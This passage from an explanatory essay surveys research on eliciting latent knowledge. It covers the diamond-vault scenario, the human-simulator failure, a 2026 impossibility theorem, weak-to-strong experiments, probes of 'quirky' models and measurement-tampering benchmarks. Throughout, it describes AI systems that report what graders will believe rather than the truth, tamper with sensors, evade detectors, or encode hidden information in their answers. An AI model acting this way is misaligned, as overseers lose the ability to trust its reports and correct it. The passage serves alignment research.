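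| What happens in the plan | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is it there? | Grader's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing screen | No | Yes | Yes |

A careful developer trains only on cases like the first two rows, where the labels are correct. Both reporters then get a perfect score, so the labels don't favor the honest one. If hidden thefts slip into the training set, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the grader's mistakes. If 20 of 10,000 labels are wrong in this way, the human simulator matches all 10,000 and the direct translator matches 9,980.

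The same thing happened with the hundred questions, where a grader's confident errors rewarded imitation and acknowledged ignorance led to a tie. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to replace confident errors with acknowledged ignorance. For example, a developer could penalize an answer only when the grader is sure another answer is clearly better, or train an AI critic to point out how the grader might be mistaken, so that the grader withholds judgment. The developer could also find and recheck the few labels that have an unusual influence on the reporter.

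The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has put more weight on mistaken labels. He argues that the best way for a sufficiently powerful AI to predict the labels will always involve predicting the person who gives them. Christiano and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the direct translator and the human simulator can fit the labels equally well. Training with a built-in bias toward the direct translator could work despite a few wrong labels, but without that bias, even perfect labels may produce a human simulator.

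### Giving the AI a better grader

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" studies the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that method would produce a bad reporter, and the builder may object that the description contradicts itself. To win, the breaker needs a case in which the AI understands a question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

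The builder first proposes using labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers through its camera, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. A viewer checks for three others, finds no sign of them, and decides that the footage is genuine. Because the operator's label records what really happened, training penalizes a reporter that imitates the viewer.

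This training does not penalize a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer who checks for all 100 weaknesses, because the operator can only invent tricks that another person could follow once they were explained. This reporter may still miss a trick that the predictor failed to notice, but the direct translator would miss it too. After training, the AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. Even a simulation of the most thorough viewer would then report that nothing was wrong.

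This counterexample assumes that the AI understands something relevant to the vault that humans do not. The builder therefore proposes using AI assistants to help people learn more. The assistants could suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. An operator who had learned from them could then label tricks that no unaided person would understand. Researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants safely, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues grant that these methods work and that the assistants honestly describe what they find.

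Even so, people and their assistants may learn more slowly than the predictor does. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the predictor, adjusts millions or billions of numbers in whatever way improves the predictions, and nobody has to understand the changes. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could take far more computing power to train. If the developer has only a little more computing power than it took to train the predictor, the assistants may use it all before they discover everything the predictor has learned. The reporter can then simulate the best-informed person that the available computing power can produce.

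Christiano and colleagues do not prove that such a gap exists. They note that the builder could win this round with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they did not have such an argument.

The builder's next proposal is to let people adopt the results of gradient descent directly. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, the developer trains a model to predict the forecasts that a person with AI help would make after adopting different possible changes to the human network. The developer then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. If the method works, the operator gets the best picture of the world that the budget allows, rather than the best one that ordinary science could have found.

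### Ontology mismatch

The best network for predicting footage may have no nodes for diamonds, robbers or rooms, or it may keep those labels but change what they mean. A person could use it to predict every pixel and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault. This is an ontology mismatch, in which the AI's model of the world has no parts that match the concepts humans use.

An AI might model the vault as atoms, while people think of solid objects. It might also use concepts more abstract than ours, forecasting events from principles about how ideas spread through a society without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which a model's internal workings are useful for prediction but do not resemble anything a person would call a concept. They point out that researchers can recognize some of the computations inside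 large language models but cannot recognize many others.

People might still be able to work out the correspondence. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the program. It might have taken civilization tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but with the code, people might need only a few years to find themselves in it. The right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. But the builder has to describe how people would recognize it for any network. Otherwise the developer is back to searching for a reporter that fits the labels, and may again find a human simulator.

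*Prizes for ELK proposals*, a 2022 announcement by the Alignment Research Center, which also published the original document, lists features that make the problem especially hard. After some kinds of tampering, no further action would reveal that anything was wrong. The early steps of such a plan may also look to people nothing like any tampering they could detect. Graders would then learn nothing about sophisticated attacks by practicing on crude ones.

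Each of the builder's proposals brings the grader closer to knowing everything the AI knows. Imitative generalization even gives the grader that knowledge, but in a form that does not help answer the question, so it is not enough for informed oversight.

This is a strong argument against any grader that a developer could use in practice. It is weaker against an ideal grader, because the Alignment Research Center expects that people could eventually understand the missing facts with enough time or AI assistance. The verdict of someone who understood those facts would still be a good proxy. But nobody can collect that verdict in time, so training has to use the verdicts of people who don't yet understand them, on questions simple enough for those people to judge.

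Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed training a model on a sequence of graders, each more careful or better informed than the last, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The center's *ELK prize results* objects that if the sequence ends at grader number 20, the model may learn to imitate a hypothetical grader number 30, who is better than all the others but still misses some tampering. Labeling each verdict with the grader's number does not solve this, because the model may learn how the developer produced the data and then behave badly when asked about a grader who could never have existed.

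Christiano and colleagues list Goodhart's law among the topics their work mostly leaves aside, but the vault example involves optimization. If the owner picked plans at random, hardly any would both steal the diamond and leave perfect footage. The AI searches for plans that produce good footage, so it can find one of these among a vast number of others. A human simulator would not prevent this, because the search would then favor plans that fool both the grader and the reporter.

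### What would count as a solution

A training method fails the test if anyone can describe one coherent case that defeats it, even an unlikely one. One objection is that real AI systems may never be as alien as those in the counterexamples, which the Alignment Research Center acknowledges might not come up in practice. People don't need a method that works on every conceivable mind to use the AI systems they actually build.

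Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works for AI at about the human level could break down soon after AI passes that level, leaving no time to invent another. Evidence of the problem might also not appear until the danger was close. Working on simple extreme cases is also fast, because researchers can examine many ideas on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Even if the search failed, people would learn what to watch for in real systems.

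These are good reasons to do the research, but they do not show that the failures are probable. A counterexample shows only that a method is not guaranteed to work. Christiano and colleagues were unsure how hard the problem was. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also argues that its counterexamples shouldn't be dismissed just because they use Bayesian networks. A real predictor would be a mixture of shortcuts, correlations and other methods, and some of its reasoning would probably resemble a Bayesian network. The paper gives no reason to expect the extra messiness to make honesty easier to train, and suggests that it would more likely make training harder.

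A solution must also add little to the time the AI takes to train and run, and the AI must predict about as well with a reporter as without one. A cautious developer might accept an AI that is much slower or less accurate, but others might not. Christiano and colleagues expect strong incentives to deploy systems that choose plans nobody understands, if such systems prove very effective. Developers would still have those incentives if the safe version were much slower or less accurate.

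The standard is lenient in one respect, because a solution only has to answer questions that already make sense to people and have a clear answer. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields. If someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, and nobody has touched it, the AI should say yes. If a thief has swapped the chair for a copy, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The AI does not have to settle harder questions about identity, such as how many parts of a ship a crew can replace before it becomes a different ship.

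Christiano and colleagues hope that simple questions are enough, even if they seem to leave out most of what people care about. They reason that if people are alive, well and free to keep learning, their future selves can decide the harder questions. The researchers also admit that simple questions would miss subtle manipulation. For example, someone might watch a ten-second advertisement designed to make them devote their life to making paperclips five years later, and no question they knew how to ask would expose it. As a remedy, the researchers tentatively suggest comparing many equally acceptable futures and distrusting a conclusion that the person reaches in only one of them.

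The restriction to clear questions leaves another difficulty. Once a screen covers the camera, the diamond's location may no longer affect the footage, so training a predictor only to forecast footage does little to make it track the diamond, though it would still need to represent the screen. *Is ELK enough?*, which reports joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, argues that even when a plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond, a direct translator for some reasonable kinds of predictor would say the diamond was in the vault wherever it really was. A grader would therefore do better to ask whether the footage shows what is really happening than to ask only about the diamond.

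### Is honesty simpler to learn?

The labels fit the direct translator and the human simulator equally well, but there is a natural reason to expect training to produce the direct translator. The predictor has already computed what is going on, so a direct translator only has to put it into words, whereas a human simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons about the world. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible. Researchers have since tested the same kind of generalization in experiments, and a 2026 impossibility theorem also bears on it.

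In the worst case, though, translation could be harder than simulation. The human simulator has to describe a person's model of the world, so the simulator's size depends only on that model. The direct translator has to describe how each human concept appears in the predictor's model, and that description can become more complicated without limit as the predictor grows.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. People see only how many cells are on in each large block of the grid, and they explain the changing counts by imagining a few kinds of moving object. The predictor tracks every cell. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its description grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells in the objects. The description of the human rules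 for how objects move and collide grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating the human therefore has a shorter description than translating directly.

The problem may be worse if the predictor has already learned to predict people, because the reporter could then reuse the predictor's model of human reasoning. Preventing this would not remove the problem, since a reporter could still learn to simulate a person on its own.

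Another hope is that an AI will learn honesty while it is simple and keep it as it improves, because a small update is easier to learn than a switch to simulating people. Some contest entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors and penalizing large differences between successive reporters. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way of representing the world alongside the old one. Translating the new representation might require a large change to the reporter from the start, even while that representation had little influence on the predictions. Learning to keep translating the old representation and simulate a human for the new one could be easier.

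### Penalizing the human simulator

Because the two reporters can give identical answers in training, the Alignment Research Center suspects that better data alone will not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues look for regularizers, which are extra terms in training that favor some kinds of model over others. One example is a penalty for complexity, which fails if translation is the more complicated task.

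A penalty for computing time might favor the direct translator, which can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the human simulator has to reason from the footage again. But if the predictor's network has ten trillion nodes, the direct translator may have to consult a great many of them to answer even a simple question. Simulating the grader could be faster if the training questions do not require difficult reasoning. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions that would make simulation slower, so they were more hopeful about this proposal than the earlier ones.

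A related penalty depends on when the information a reporter uses becomes available. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that needs the footage is suspicious. If a thief puts up a fake screen that tears an hour later, an honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a human simulator must wait until the predictor has worked out whether the grader will see the tear.

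It is sometimes easier to predict what the grader will believe than what is true. A competent robber might first take control of the camera, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, the grader will clearly never believe in a theft, but it may still be unclear whether there will be one. A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to say that the diamond is safe whenever it can tell either that this is true or that the grader will believe it.

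The developer could also penalize a reporter for working with too many different predictors. A direct translator works only with the predictor it was made for, while a human simulator would work with many because it needs only the actions and the footage. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking whether it was attached to the expected predictor, then simulating the human if it was and outputting nonsense if it was not. The check would take little computation if the predictor had a short description, as when a few physical laws govern an enormous number of atoms.

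Finally, the developer could compare a reporter's answers across many plans. Suppose the vault stops a robber 1% of the time and tampers with the camera 1% of the time, but plans that repeatedly access one place in memory tamper 49% of the time. The grader doesn't know this, but the predictor has learned it, so it expects the diamond to look safe about half the time under those plans. A grader who sees a safe-looking diamond thinks tampering and a successful defense are about equally likely, and almost never suspects both.

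A human simulator would therefore report tampering in about 25% of these plans, a safe diamond in about 25%, and both in well under 1%, whereas independent events with those rates would coincide about 6% of the time. A direct translator would report tampering in 49%, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as independence predicts. An unexplained tendency for one event to exclude the other suggests that the reporter is inferring what happened from the footage.

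A reporter could learn to hide this pattern by adjusting its answers. It would first have to identify where the grader's expectations about the footage are wrong, and doing that by running the predictor many times could be slower than answering truthfully. But a much smaller model might reveal the same mistakes. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the grader's network, running a model twice the grader's size would take almost no compute by comparison. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

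The 2022 contest drew 197 proposals, and the center awarded a total of $274,000 for 56 of them. Proposals won prizes if they survived the known counterexamples, but the center found new counterexamples to the winners. One winning idea was that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in a reporter's answers. Imagine a thief who takes one second to put a false picture in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames, and a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe," although almost nothing has changed. To penalize the switch, the developer needs a way to measure how much the world has changed. The predictor's internal state may not provide one, because if it represents the world in sentences, inserting "not" barely alters the text even though the sentence now describes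 a very different world.

Another group of entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers helped a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Direct translation should help because it conveys what the predictor has worked out. But a reporter could also use its answers as a code. When the footage is consistent with several stories about what happened off camera, the reporter could pick whichever story gave the second AI the most information, whether or not it was true.

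Christiano and colleagues still saw some use in the proposals despite these failures. Given a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and regularizers, and reject a plan if any reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that fails on a hard case will probably give the answer a person would have given, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it. This method would fail if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. It also requires at least one reporter to detect the problem, and the researchers expected it to fail for large enough models that had learned to run their own searches.

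## Whether correct feedback on easy questions yields honest answers on hard ones

In the vault example, a direct translator and a human simulator can both answer every training question correctly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two theorems about which one training will produce. The grader in these theorems can be a person or a program, so they replace the human simulator with an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the grader would believe.

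### Truthful and honest answers

The theorems use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Some variables represent facts about the world, while others represent the AI's decisions or its reward. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the AI knows the fact when it decides. Such facts are observable for the AI, and all others are latent for it. Different facts may be observable or latent for the people who train the AI.

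One running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. The AI and its developers read the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can reward it for stating the temperature correctly. But no instrument records sunshine. Since sunshine affects the measurements, the AI may be able to infer from them whether the sun was shining, but the developers cannot check its answer. In the diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements but not to the reward.

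An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most likely to be true. An honest answer can be false because of bad information, as when a soccer referee repeats a wrong call from linesmen who are right 99% of the time. It can also be false because of a bad model of the world, as when a referee wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes and overrules a correct call.

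The paper proves that honest and truthful answers coincide if the AI is capable enough and its observations settle the question. The proof uses an earlier result that any agent that performs almost optimally under every change in its environment must have learned an almost accurate model of how that environment works. If the observations settle the question, such a model gives the true answer a probability above one half, so the AI's best guess is true.

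Rewarding true answers also encourages honesty in an AI that is unsure, because the answer it thinks is most likely to be true is also the one most likely to earn the reward. A grader who always knew the truth could therefore make honesty the AI's best strategy for earning reward.

### Predictable mistakes and missing questions

Now suppose that an AI labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and earns a point whenever an engineer agrees. The AI is 90% sure that one piece is faulty, but it is also 80% sure that the engineer will judge it correct. Answering "correct" earns 0.8 points on average, and answering "faulty" earns 0.2. An AI that maximizes its reward will answer "correct," even though it believes the code is probably faulty.

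This argument is essentially the whole proof of the theorem about learnable mistakes. A grader makes a learnable mistake when the AI's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the grader makes one during training, every robustly capable AI (one that always acts optimally for the training reward) is an evaluation simulator. The grader's confident errors had the same effect in the hundred-question example.

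Unpredictable mistakes are much less harmful. If the engineer misjudged a random 30% of all code, the AI would expect the verdict "faulty" with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, so the honest answer would still earn the most.

The impossibility theorem covers the case where the training feedback contains no mistakes. Suppose the engineer judges every piece of training code correctly but would miss subtle bugs in harder code, which the developers therefore leave out. Throughout training, an AI that always says what the engineer believes then gives the same answers as one that always says what is true. It gets a perfect score, but repeats the engineer's mistakes on the harder code. If the training method does not favor some AIs with perfect training scores over others, it may produce this one.

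Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The AI remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. An AI that could not understand the harder code would also mislabel some of it, but that would be a failure of capability. An evaluation simulator may mislabel code that it understands.

Every reward this AI received was correct, so rechecking the training labels would reveal no errors, and training didn't select for exploiting a grader's mistakes. The AI learned only from those rewards. One could still call the reward flawed as a general rule, because the engineer's verdicts on the harder code would have favored wrong answers, but nobody collected those verdicts. The engineer's ignorance mattered because it meant that training left out the questions that would have distinguished the two goals.

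### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

According to the theorem, an indifferent method *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but the theorem gives no probability. By the same argument, an indifferent method may instead produce an honest AI, since an honest AI also performs perfectly in training.

Under the paper's definition, a method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A method that always led to honesty for some unknown reason would count as indifferent until someone discovered the reason. So the theorem limits only what developers can guarantee, which is a weaker result than its title suggests.

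The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no training strategy based only on feedback about an AI's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. The proof supports this only under the assumption of indifference. A training strategy includes a learning algorithm, which favors some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues recognized that this preference could favor honesty if the model already represents the truth, or imitation if it is already good at predicting people.

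Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. This assumption makes honesty easier to achieve, but the ambiguity between the two goals arises even when the AI has a belief that corresponds to every question. Without shared variables, the AI might have no belief about what a question refers to, so the paper's definition of honesty might not apply.

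The theorem about learnable mistakes depends on a stronger idealization, in which the AI acts optimally and its answers affect only its reward. A real model has limited data and may never learn to predict the grader's mistakes, so it could remain more honest than the reward encourages it to be.

The impossibility result concerns feedback on behavior. A developer who could read an AI's beliefs from its internal activations could reward it for reporting them, or use the beliefs without asking the AI. The paper suggests interpretability methods as a possible source of feedback.

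### Students that outperform their supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether real models copy their graders' mistakes, using a small language model in place of the human grader. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and finetuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Some labels were wrong, so the student could have learned to reproduce the small model's mistakes.

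To measure success, the researchers also finetuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. They then calculated

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor).

In one image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student was right 64.2% of the time, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or about 42%.

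The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when the two models were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several chatbot answers people preferred. Reward models perform this task in RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

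On the language benchmarks, the researchers got better results by rewarding the student during training for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

These results are consistent with the theorem about learnable mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. The students did better because they had not learned all the supervisor's mistakes. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

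The researchers then made the mistakes trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked the student for its own. The average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and the bonus for confidence raised it only to about 5%. In a simpler experiment, they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the student will learn, which depends heavily on whether the student can predict the mistakes.

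Human graders may be much easier to imitate than small language models. Burns and colleagues expect future models to have detailed representations of human behavior, and they list this among the ways their setup could be too easy. It could also be too easy because the students had already trained on human-written text about similar tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit. The image experiment avoids this second problem because its student had never trained on image labels.

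Theorists have since offered several reasons why a student can surpass its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists a richer representation of the task, stronger or different constraints on the student's training, and stopping training before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. None of these is a preference for honesty. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that also favor limited training, and supervisors whose confidence matches their accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of student, that only part of a supervisor's error passes to the student, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best teacher.

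### Better methods and their need for answers

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports much better results than earlier work from discarding labels that are probably wrong. A small network uses the weak supervisor's internal activations to predict whether each label is correct. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, training on the remaining labels worked as well as training on correct ones, and sometimes better. The method suits supervision by a weaker AI, but nobody can read a human grader's activations in the same way.

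Another large improvement came from AI agents that did the research themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. Agents running on Claude then spent five more days, and a total of 800 research hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. The task, predicting preferences between chat answers, was similar to the one on which the 2023 students had done worst.

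While they worked, the agents could measure how much of the gap they had recovered, which requires correct answers. On questions nobody can answer, they would have had no score to improve. Anthropic says the main difficulty is finding measures that agents can optimize without overfitting to them. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production, so the 97% is better evidence of what agents can achieve on a fixed test than of a general solution.

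Reinforcement learning experiments show that what a model has learned beforehand strongly affects what it learns from limited or unreliable feedback. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several model families with very few problems, noisy rewards, or rewards that the models generated themselves. Some models improved on new problems, and their reward rose slowly over a long period. Others quickly reached the maximum reward and had mostly memorized the training problems. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters failed under all three conditions, but succeeded under all three after finetuning on written-out reasoning and further training on text from the relevant field.

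The model's earlier training changed what it learned from the same kind of feedback, which supports the hope that developers can create a bias toward honesty. But Rahman and colleagues measured whether models solved new problems, and a model biased toward solving problems could still tend to tell graders what the graders already believe.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The weak supervisors in these experiments made mistakes during training, whereas the impossibility theorem concerns the case in which every label is correct but the hard questions are missing. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested this case with four sets of questions that ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. Language models with up to 70 billion parameters often did as well on hard questions after training on easy ones as after training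 on hard ones.

This is modest evidence that training does not usually produce evaluation simulators. A model trained on correct answers to third-grade questions could have learned to answer everything as a bright third-grader would, but these models did not. However, nothing in the training pointed to a particular grader whose limits a model could have learned to imitate.

Burns and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern in chess, using puzzles rated for difficulty on the same scale as players. They trained models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. The models improved on puzzles well above the cutoff, often up to about 1500, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

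*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, using estimates of how hard each question was for language models. It confirmed that the benefit of training fell significantly as the gap between the training level and the test level widened, whether the models moved from easy questions to hard ones or the reverse. Experiments with a small gap can therefore make generalization look more reliable than it is.

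A model that answers a hard question wrongly may not know the answer, or it may know and say something else. Experiments that record only whether the output was right cannot distinguish between these cases, so researchers also look inside the models.

### Reading the answer from a model's activations

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that sometimes gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. They finetuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition questions, for example, a model learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

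The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on only Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. This recreates the ambiguity in the impossibility theorem. On Alice's questions, the truth always matches what the model has learned to output, so a probe could have learned to detect either.

Most probes learned to detect the truth. Each probe's score is the probability that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hardest questions. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

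A language model processes information in a series of layers, and the choice of which layer to probe mattered. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth whatever name was in the prompt, but some probes in later layers tracked what the model was about to output. So Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of question used in training. This rule needs no labels for Bob's answers.

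This is the clearest positive result for the approach, since correct labels on easy questions led to the truth on hard ones, even though a rival rule fit the labels equally well. But finetuning had taught the models both right and wrong answers, with a single name signaling which to give. Wen and colleagues had little success detecting errors inside a model that had learned through ordinary training to mislead graders.

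A developer can check whether the model is processing a question in an unusual way without reading its answer. Mallen and colleagues found that such a detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a wider variety of detectors. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers thought high-stakes uses would need better methods.

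Sometimes a model's words are enough to reveal what it knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fit a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers uncovered the secret most effectively by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Like the quirky models, these models had secrets that researchers had planted and could check.

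### Consistency without labels

Some researchers have tried to avoid human labels. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite values. Truth has this property, so researchers hope the search will find it. On the quirky models, the method recovered 54% of the difference when it used only Alice's easy questions, but just 15% when it used all the data, including the hard questions it was supposed to help with.

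A later method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and the assistant performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. But a human grader's beliefs can also be consistent, so consistency alone does not distinguish an honest model from a human simulator.

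Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something stands out to the model more than truth does. Each of their math problems came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and in one version they added to the prompt that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

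They also used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy. These methods included a probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the size of numbers. If a model represents what people believe more prominently than what is true, the same failure could produce a human simulator.

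The easy-to-hard probe did better at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. On the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Another test mixed math solutions with claims about how society should be run, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the politics, but every method was about equally confident about both. Combining several methods helped only partly. The researchers did not test finetuning methods like those in the weak-to-strong experiments. A developer using any of these methods on questions beyond human ability would have no labels to show that it had failed.

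### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested the vault scenario experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They generated short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a virtual vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements then check the contents: their shine, their hardness, and whether a printed list of them includes a diamond. In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector's code fakes the other two measurements.

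The researchers split the programs into a trusted set, in which the measurements were always right, and an untrusted set, in which tampering sometimes made all three measurements falsely indicate success. A language model learned to predict the measurements in both sets. A detector then had to separate real successes from faked ones without access to the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

Training a detector only on the trusted set tests whether correct feedback on easy cases is enough, and it was not the best approach. Four other techniques beat the simple ones on the vault programs. One of them used cases where the measurements disagreed, as when a robber fools two sensors but not the third. A probe trained to recognize these failed attempts could also recognize many successful ones.

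In another set, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that had to reach a profit target and might deceive its auditors instead. Some probes trained only on the easy, correctly labeled stories scored well below 0.5 on the hard ones, which means they tended to rate faked successes above real ones. The probe based on failed attempts did better but was still far from perfect.

In the most realistic set, the question was whether a program that passed its tests was correct, and no technique did better than the simple ones. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether this was due to a weakness of their techniques or a flaw in the data, which contained no obvious traces of failed tampering. Christiano and colleagues' hardest cases also lack traces that people could recognize.

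The researchers created all the tampering in these experiments themselves, and no AI was trying to avoid detection. If a developer penalized an AI whenever a detector caught it tampering, the AI could avoid the penalty by not tampering or by tampering in ways the detector missed.

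## How much a grader must know, and attempts to supply it

Developers can try to give graders the knowledge they lack instead of reading the AI's activations. An AI can exploit only the mistakes it can predict, so graders don't need to know the whole truth. But it isn't enough for them to be cleverer than the AI.

### Errors the AI cannot predict

According to *Informed oversight*, an article on the technical explainer website Arbital, training on approval works on the condition that the grader's estimate of an output's quality is efficient relative to the AI. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines someone's estimates as efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of their errors. It compares this to stock prices, which can turn out to be badly wrong even though hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over the next month.

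Write Q(y) for the quality of output y and A(y) for the grader's approval of it, on the same scale. Let K be everything the AI knows. Approval is efficient relative to the AI if, for every output y,

E[A(y) | K] = E[Q(y) | K],

where E[… | K] is the average value that the AI should expect, given what it knows. The output with the highest expected approval is then also the one with the highest expected quality, so an AI that seeks approval does the best work it can.

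Suppose an AI recommends one of two sites for a well, and a grader with only regional statistics gives each site a 30% chance of having water. One site has water and the other doesn't, so both ratings are far off. But if the AI has only the same statistics, it cannot tell which rating is too high, so the grader meets the condition while knowing almost nothing about either site.

Suppose the AI has also read a survey that puts the chance of water at 80% in the north and 10% in the south. The AI can then predict that the grader underrates the northern site by 50 points and overrates the southern one by 20. Recommending either site earns the same approval, so training gives the AI no reason to choose the better one. Even a grader who is a much better geologist than the AI can't fix this without the survey.

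Training can still work despite some predictable errors, such as those of the engineer who misjudges a random 30% of all code. An AI can predict that this engineer will underrate honest answers, but honest answers still get the highest reward. Predictable errors do harm when they are large enough to change which output gets the highest reward, or to produce a tie.

### Puzzles for a grader who is smarter than the AI

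A grader who could beat the AI at every task may still fail the condition, because the AI may have thought of something while choosing its output that the grader did not. Arbital illustrates this with work that is easy to produce but hard to check.

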